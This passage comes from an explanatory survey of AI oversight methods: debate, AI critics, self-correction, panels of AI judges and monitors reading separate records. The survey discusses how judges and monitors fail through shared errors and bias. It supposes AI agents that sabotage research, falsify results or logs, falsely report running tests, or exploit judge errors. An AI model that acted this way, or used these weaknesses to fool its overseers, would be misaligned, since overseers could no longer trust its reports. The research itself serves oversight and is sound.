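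In the example, Bob can give each of Alice's 1,000 statements a probability of 0.999, which matches his belief that one of them is false. To win, Alice has to identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. She can't do this reliably because she doesn't know where the divisor is either. Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice has.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires that small errors in Bob's probabilities do not change the conclusion. Suppose the number is prime and all 1,000 statements are true. Bob can still give each one a probability of 0.999, and an honest Alice would have to show that the right figure is 1. Such a small difference is very hard to demonstrate, but over 1,000 steps it separates a sound argument from one expected to contain an error. Honest debaters therefore need arguments that don't depend on long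 chains of steps that all have to hold, and nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with trained language models. They reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### What a safety case needs from the judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it after deployment. The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest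 in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors.

The second claim depends on what the judge can know. Skill at debate leads to honesty only if honest arguments win, which requires the debate to end in statements the judge can check correctly. Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm, since training averages over many debates. Systematic mistakes are much more serious, because training rewards any debater that exploits them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a possible remedy.

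The judge also needs access to the facts that would settle the dispute. If the agent reports that an experiment succeeded, a debate can narrow the disagreement to one line in a log file, but the judge has to be able to open the file and trust that it is genuine. If the agent could have altered the log and no other record exists, both debaters may lack the fact they need. More rounds of debate cannot supply it, so the company has to secure its records before the agent starts work.

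## One model criticising another's answer, or its own

A debate can settle a question only if it ends in a statement that the judge can check. A critic tries to supply that statement directly, by pointing to a fault in an answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes one test of this that uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause in the puzzle sets a condition on three true-or-false variables, and the solver has to find values that satisfy every clause. This can take an enormous amount of computation. But if a proposed solution is wrong, a critic can name a clause that it breaks, and the judge can confirm this by looking up only three values. The judge already had the puzzle and the solution, so the critique adds computation but no new data.

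A judge can check a broken clause, whoever names it, just as it can check the factors of 1,022,117. A bare "this is wrong" is only testimony. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a critic finds a real fault in 60% of the wrong ones but invents a fault in 20% of the right ones. A judge who rejects every answer the critic objects to is right 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8), while a judge who checks each objection and rejects only when it holds up is right 80% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1). If the critic starts objecting to everything, its objections carry no information as testimony, but the judge who checks them is still right 80% of the time, as long as the critic keeps naming the real faults it finds.

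This advantage applies only to objections. A single input can prove that a program is wrong, but not that it is right. A critic's approval is therefore still testimony, and to weigh it the judge has to know how often the critic misses errors.

### A critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky and colleagues, tests how much a critic helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model also plays the critic, which reads the solution and says why it agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Consultancy is the same procedure without the critic. Neither procedure requires a model to defend an assigned answer.

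The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for rejections combines the share of a judge's rejections that were correct with the share of wrong answers it rejected. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent one for approvals. If 75% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%.

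The table shows how much higher this score was with debate than with consultancy. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
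| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong answer on 18.3% of all puzzles after consultancy and 8.3% after debate, and it almost never rejected a right answer in either case.

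One contest problem shows how a critic can do this. The task was to construct a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total from n upwards, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement, found no error and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then built a three-node example that neither debater had tried, saw that the program got it wrong, and rejected the program.

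A different judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed an equally good criticism. The critic correctly said that a short program would fail when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case, and approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained, and neither held in the other two. Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this alone doesn't explain why debate helped in only three pairings, because it was true of the strong model in all five. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly judged 76% to 91% of the solutions.

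The best evidence for the first condition comes from changing the judge. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same 122B model that played the critic cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score barely moved, but the judge's consultancy score rose from 69% to 81%, because the larger judge could find many of the faults without help. Evidence for the second condition is weaker. No pairing combined a better critic with a judge that failed to check, so it is unclear how much harm the lack of checking did by itself.

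In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's. An overseer could have skipped the judge and accepted the critic's verdict with about the same result. A judge's checks should matter more when the critic is careless or dishonest, but the experiment did not include a critic that was trying to mislead.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening message. Without the later rebuttals, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. On the code tasks, a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution was not an effective substitute for the critic. Adding one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. The researchers did not run this comparison on the puzzles.

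The 14-point gain on code also depended on instructing the judge to distrust the proposer and look for a counterexample, which sometimes led it to invent bugs. Simpler instructions raised its consultancy score by 8 points and cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge, and the two that failed also had some of the weakest judges. A Claude Opus model labelled which verdicts involved real checking, and no human verified the labels.

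### When a second look makes answers worse

The simplest arrangement is for a model to review its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some of the earlier studies that reported gains had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The key added information about which answers were right, and this prevented the model from replacing them.

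Other gains came from describing the task more fully in the review prompt than in the original prompt, as one earlier study did. When Huang and colleagues gave the model the full description from the start, it scored 81.8%, and reviewing its answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for why strong models have so little to gain. Let a be the model's accuracy before review, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

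change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h.

At 50% accuracy, a review helps if it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. At GPT-4's 95.5%, the correction rate has to be 21 times the spoiling rate to break even. Zhang found that Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 19% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it started at only 17.4%. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would lose about 8 points. A starting score of 17.4% is very low for problems this easy, so the model may not have properly attempted many of them until the second pass.

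Zhang found that reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, which covered 29 models with publicly available weights. Models trained to reason had mixed results. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones, although a length limit cut off about half of its first attempts. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 gained 11 points on questions about cause and effect.

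In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found more consistent gains from self-correction with newer models, especially when answers were easy to check. The table compares logic puzzles like the 3-SAT example with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

| Model | Logic puzzles: before → after review | Expert questions: before → after review |
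| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for puzzles, 2.5 for questions) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On the logic puzzles, a model can check its solution clause by clause, so it has a reliable reason to keep a right answer. No model changed its answer from right to wrong on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer from wrong to right on 10.6% and from right to wrong on 9.3%, a net gain of about one percentage point. Weaker models gained more on these questions, but their gains are hard to interpret. A model that is right 13.5% of the time on multiple-choice questions may be doing worse than guessing, and could then improve by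 changing answers at random.

Gemini Pro may have gained less because it already checks its work while reasoning. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviewing an answer with using the same computation to sample more answers and take a vote, so a developer can't tell from these results whether reviewing is the better use of the extra computation.

### A fresh conversation or a different model

Models struggle to correct themselves partly because they are reading their own words. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. If a model recovered from an error 80% of the time in a user's message, a gap of this size would mean recovering about 28% of the time in its own answer.

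The models clearly had the knowledge to fix many of these errors, because adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap. Tsui traces the problem to ordinary training datasets, whose examples rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Examples written by reasoning models contain far more corrections, so models trained on them should have a smaller gap.

But Tsui had planted most of these errors. When the models saw their own natural errors presented as a user's, they caught only 4% to 11% of them. Presenting a model's text as someone else's can correct its bias against revising its own work, but it gives the model no new knowledge.

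A reviewer in a fresh conversation has the same advantage. It has the same training as the author and usually less information, since it has not seen the discussion that led to the answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several kinds of review on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each containing five planted errors. A single review in the original conversation had an F1 score of 27.1%, and one in a fresh conversation scored 28.6%, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%. The original version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that a review in a fresh conversation also beat a single review in the original conversation, but the revised version finds no significant advantage.

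A different model may know things that the model that wrote the answer does not, and it may make different mistakes. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The scoring program looked for Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered their scores. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output, and left out one run because of doubts about its origin.

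In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tracked what happened after reviewers objected to a model's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and each reviewer saw the same solutions in a separate request. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini read the criticism and revised its answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Answers repaired / spoiled | Final accuracy |
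| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 / 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 / 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 / 0 | 52% |

The same model found the most errors, but it also rejected a third of its own correct answers. These rejections did little damage only because Gemini left most of the rejected answers unchanged. The three correct answers it did change became wrong.

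Gemini's and gpt-oss-20B's verdicts were about equally accurate, at 75% and 78%, but gpt-oss-20B's carried more information (about 0.3 bits per answer, compared with 0.2) because its objections were almost always justified. A model that acts on every objection to its answers needs a reviewer whose objections are that reliable. However, the comparison is small, the difference between 58% and 64% is not significant, and 16% of gpt-oss-20B's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals. Tanveer also changed both the reviewer's developer and its ability, so the experiment doesn't show that using a different developer's model helps in itself.

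### Running the work instead of reading it

A model reviewing another's answer can still lack the fact that would expose an error. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, points out that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own criticism cannot identify what is missing. A reviewer that can search for a document or run a program gets new data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier work and found that self-correction had succeeded more clearly when the model had such an extra source of information.

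The judge that imagined a special case for zero could have settled the matter by running the program. A good set of tests also protects right answers, as the answer key did for GPT-4, because an author has no reason to revise a program that passes. A test result is therefore more useful than an equally confident opinion, but it still depends on what the test checks.

Elasky and colleagues used AI reviewers to audit BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, and found many faulty tests. The reviewers flagged problems in 646 tasks. One test required a program to produce three files with the same name in the same folder, which no file system allows. A critic could truthfully report that a correct program fails this test, and a judge who trusted the test would reject the program. The debates helped uncover such cases, because when two models both argue well and still disagree, the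 task itself may be faulty.

### Critics trained to help people

A critic can save a human judge a lot of searching. Saunders and colleagues trained models on human-written criticisms of summaries, then gave the models' criticisms to people who were looking for flaws. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that someone had written to mislead them.

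The same study found that the models were better at recognising that an answer had a flaw than at saying what it was, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. When a model can't explain a flaw that the overseer can't see, the overseer has to decide whether to trust the model's verdict with no explanation to check.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated criticisms of those programs, and the researchers trained CriticGPT by rewarding the kinds of criticism the contractors preferred. Because each program contained a known bug, the contractors could tell whether a criticism had found a real one.

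CriticGPT caught more of the bugs inserted into programs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Longer lists of complaints included more real bugs and more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's list caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented ones.

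When most programs are sound, a critic's false alarms can outweigh the benefit of the bugs it finds. Suppose 10 programs in 100 have a serious bug, and a critic finds 8 of them but also reports a nonexistent bug in 20% of the other 90. It raises 26 alarms, of which 18 are false. A reviewer who trusts every alarm misjudges 20 programs, twice as many as someone who approves everything. Checking each alarm correctly would reduce the errors to 2, but 18 of the 26 checks would find no serious bug.

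Some invented faults come from gaps in the critic's knowledge. In Song's experiment, reviewer models from other developers wrongly flagged a tool or feature mentioned in Claude's work as nonexistent 136 times, according to an unverified keyword count. Training can also make critics invent more faults, as it did for the debate-trained critics that learned to object to almost everything.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless, then showed people the ones where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the people reviewing them agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated examples that had been called flawless without a critic's help, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison combines two benefits, because the critic both chose which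 examples people looked at again and told them what to look for.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to a better model, because that would have required training runs with and without the critic. They warned that a critic can remove some human biases while adding consistent errors of its own, and that training on those errors could make the model worse.

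## Panels of AI judges and monitors

An overseer who doubts a single reviewer can ask several models for a verdict and go with the majority. Researchers often build these panels from different companies' models, hoping that differently trained models will make different mistakes. If each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently, Condorcet's theorem implies that a larger panel is more accurate.

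The judges on a panel usually read the same material, so most of its benefit has to come from averaging out errors. This works only if the judges are wrong about different items.

### The effective number of votes

Score a judge's error on an item as 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each of k judges has errors with the same variance, σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 1, the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. If r is 0, learning that one judge is wrong gives no hint about another. The share of the panel that is wrong on an item is the average of the k errors. Its variance combines k terms of σ² with k(k − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of judges:

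Var(average) = ( kσ² + k(k − 1) × rσ² ) / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's. Liu and colleagues applied this measure to group discussion. Its formula is the one Leslie Kish used in 1965 for surveys, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

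As the panel grows, the effective number of independent votes, n, approaches a ceiling of 1/r, where r is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.4, five judges count as 1.9 independent votes, ten as 2.2 and a hundred as 2.46, just short of the ceiling of 2.5.

### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, from seven developers. The main dataset, MNLI, consisted of 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the judges had to classify each pair by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

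The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Groups of five judges were already worth 1.96 independent votes on average.

The average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%, practically the same as its best member (71.8%). Kohli also simulated judges that made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, but independently of each other. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Results were similar on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on a test of which hypothesis better explains an observation (AlphaNLI), and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers.

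| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best member | Simulated independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's best judge is a demanding baseline, because an overseer needs items with known answers to identify that judge. An overseer who would otherwise pick a judge at random gains 4.5 points on MNLI by using the panel instead.

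All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 290 of those (90.9%), but unanimous verdicts from nine equally accurate, independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where any judge dissented.

Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

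More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy to 72.2%, even though this method used the correct answers to set the weights. A method that infers each judge's reliability from how often the judges agree lowered accuracy to 70.7%, probably because it can rate judges as reliable when they share mistakes. Across all four datasets, no consistently effective method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel helped more, raising accuracy by 1.3 points.

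### How much of the correlation is a shared flaw

Judges' errors can correlate even if the judges share no flaw, because some items are harder than others. Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes for ten human annotators by drawing labels at random from the hundred that people had given each item. The draws for any given item are independent, so only differences between items can make the errors correlate. The ten annotators were still equivalent to only 5.8 independent votes on MNLI. A fair target for a panel of this size is therefore closer to six votes than nine, but the panel's 2.18 is far below that.

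Imperfect answer keys can also make judges look more alike than they are. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that random noise in the measure of true quality can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. For example, if 51 people choose one label and 49 choose another, nine judges who all choose the second label are counted as sharing an error. Such noise can't explain most of Kohli's result, because the judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and because RewardBench has fixed correct answers.

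The same problem is more serious in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. But part of a forecast's error comes from unpredictable chance, so even two perfect forecasters with the same information would have a correlation of 1 between their errors. A high correlation may mean that forecasters share a bias, or only that their individual forecasts contain little random noise. These models shared at least some bias, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

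### Adding judges and swapping them

The formula predicts that a much larger panel of similar judges will be worth little more. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested this with 32 models on the same three kinds of language task. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth about two votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges were worth.

That measure records only whether a judge is right or wrong. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels. A judge who chooses the second label and one who chooses the third both count as wrong, even though three times as many people chose the second. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the share of judges who chose each label with the share of people who did. A random sample of people gives an estimate of how the hundred annotators split, and a larger sample gives a better one. On AlphaNLI, the 32 judges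 estimated the split about as well as 3.4 people would. Another measure is the number of people whose errors would vary as much as the judges' errors do.

| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective votes, nine judges (Kohli) | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, 32 judges | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| People who would estimate the human split equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
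| People whose errors would be equally varied | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The highest figures are the least useful to most overseers. A panel whose members err in many different ways can still be far from the human answer on average, and Li and colleagues construct a case where greater variety accompanies a worse estimate. They also project that an unlimited number of similar judges would estimate the split about as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people, so 32 judges provide nearly all of the benefit.

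Choosing the members carefully helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five or seven judges on these tasks and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. A panel of the most accurate individual judges was never the best choice. Those judges mostly duplicated one another, and replacing one or two of them raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and increased the variety of errors by 25% to 56%. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. But the search used the human labels to choose the replacements, so an overseer would need a good sample of labelled items to do the same.

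### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of shared errors in two large public collections of multiple-choice results, one from the company HuggingFace covering 349 models and the other, Stanford's Helm, covering 71. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace the figures were 42% and 13%.

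Models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. By the study's estimates, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agree on their errors more often, by about 5 points on HuggingFace and 14 on Helm. On Helm, then, choosing two strong models reduces a panel's independence far more than choosing two from the same developer.

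*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend with a stricter measure. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

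Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this trend. If a key is wrong, two strong models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors counted against strong models than against weak ones. The trend is still worrying for oversight, because overseers are most likely to rely on AI judges when the models are too capable for people to check.

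Other evidence suggests that choosing models from different developers does little to ensure that their errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same developer had an average error correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

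Shared errors also bias a judge toward models similar to itself. A judge that relies on its own knowledge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

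### A panel that beat all its members

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check 12,726 product descriptions from an online shop. Each of these 21 judges decided whether a description supported, contradicted or left open a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth only 2.6 independent votes. Its majority was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge and 88.0% for the average one.

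Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model and 0.34 between judges that used different models.

The panel's lead is probably smaller than it looks. A program had created the descriptions and labeled each one. When the panel's majority matched the label, the researchers accepted the label as correct. An expert decided only the 11% of cases where the two differed, so the panel automatically scored 100% on the other 89%. In an audit of 400 of those cases, an expert rejected the panel's answer in 12. Applying the audit's error rates to the whole set lowers the panel's accuracy by about 2 points, to 93%. Some judges would also gain credit for correct answers that the scoring had marked wrong, so the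 gap between the panel and its best member is uncertain.

But a panel with few effective votes can in principle also beat its members, because r describes pairs of judges, while a majority vote depends on larger groups. The table shows two hypothetical panels of three judges, each tested on 100 items.

| Items, out of 100 | Panel A | Panel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each judge is wrong on | 20 | 20 |
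| Each pair of judges is wrong together on | 8 | 8 |
| All three are wrong on | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two are wrong on | 0 | 24 |
| The majority is wrong on | 8 | 24 |

Every pair of judges in both panels has an error correlation of (0.08 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25, so each panel's effective number of independent votes is 3 / 1.5 = 2. Panel A's majority is right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for each of its judges. Panel B's majority is right only 76% of the time, so an overseer would do better to ask any one of its judges. The effective number is a good guide to whether more judges of the same kind will help, but an overseer still has to measure the majority's accuracy directly.

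### When every judge is wrong

All three judges fail together on 8% of items in Panel A and on none in Panel B. Panel A's average correlation does not show this weakness.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 real models and reports that all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mixed set and on 6 of 200 harder ones, about 3% in each case. No method of choosing among the 15 answers could have been right on these questions, even with full information about each model's strengths. A standard statistical model that used only the average correlation predicted that all 15 would be wrong on 0.1% of the mixed set and 0.5% of the harder one. The paper notes that this comparison overstates the shortfall, and the small counts leave wide margins of error, but even the low ends of those margins, 1.9% and 1.1%, are above the predictions.

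When all the judges are wrong, the failure is more dangerous if they also give the same answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that different wrong answers at least produce a disagreement that reveals the problem. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges disagreed about the label on 22 of the 51, so an overseer could have sent those items to a person, but all nine gave the same wrong label on the other 29.

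Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can find an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and all five may have added two points for its confident tone. The scores are the same in both cases, so the overseer needs an outside measure of quality to know which is true. Disagreement among the judges shows only the part of their errors that they don't share, which averaging also removes.

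Shared errors do more damage when a developer uses the panel to choose among many answers. The more answers there are, the likelier it is that the winner owes its score to an error the judges share. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error and K the number of answers. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, and the judges have no overall tendency to score high or low, Afrin and Shihab show that the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of at most

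√( 2 × v × ln K ).

Suppose the shared part of the judges' errors has a standard deviation of one point, and each judge's private part has a standard deviation of two. With 100 answers to choose from, the limit is 6.8 points for one judge, 4.1 for a panel of five and 3.1 for a panel of a hundred. Adding judges reduces only the private part, so the limit never falls below 3.0.

An overseer can catch some shared errors by checking whether the judges contradict themselves. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the overseer can tell without knowing which claim is true. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as a correct agreement. After the researchers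 corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. The check works worst on the most consistent models, since they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

### Monitors that read different records

The limits on panels also apply to monitors that all read the same transcript. By the data processing inequality, their combined verdicts cannot contain more information about the agent's conduct than the transcript does. A developer can raise that limit by giving a monitor a record that the others have not seen.

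If an agent would report that its program passed every test whether or not it had run them, even a hundred models could not determine from the report alone whether the tests were run. A log of the agent's commands could settle the question, as long as the agent could not have altered the log.

Developers can draw on at least three kinds of record, which contain different information:

- **Actions**, such as commands, file changes and network traffic, show what the agent did but often not why.
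- **Written reasoning** can show a plan before the agent acts on it, but the agent may leave things out.
- **Activations**, the numbers inside the network while it runs, are what the model computes its text from. In Shannon's sense they contain at least as much about the model's internal state as the text does, but an overseer can use only what someone has learned to decode.

Separate monitors can miss problems that appear only when two records are combined. For example, a log may show that an agent deleted a folder, while the conversation shows whether the user had asked for this. If deletions and requests to delete are both routine, neither record looks unusual alone. Counting votes from monitors that each read one record therefore doesn't help, and the overseer needs one monitor that reads both.

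Gorbett and colleagues compared overseers that read activations with overseers that read text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a claim is true. Across five datasets and 15 models with publicly available weights, two models answering in writing both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while two probes both accepted 9.1%.

The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy. The probes' errors were slightly more correlated (0.28) than those of the written answers (0.25). The probes were also trained on claims with known answers, so some of the gain may come from that extra data rather than from the activations. The comparison was between two readings of text and two readings of activations, so it does not show what an overseer would gain by combining one of each.

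Pairing models from different families also made little difference in this study. With one type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of these joint mistakes, so reducing it by this much lowered the share by about one percentage point. Choosing a more accurate overseer could matter much more, since the share varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs.

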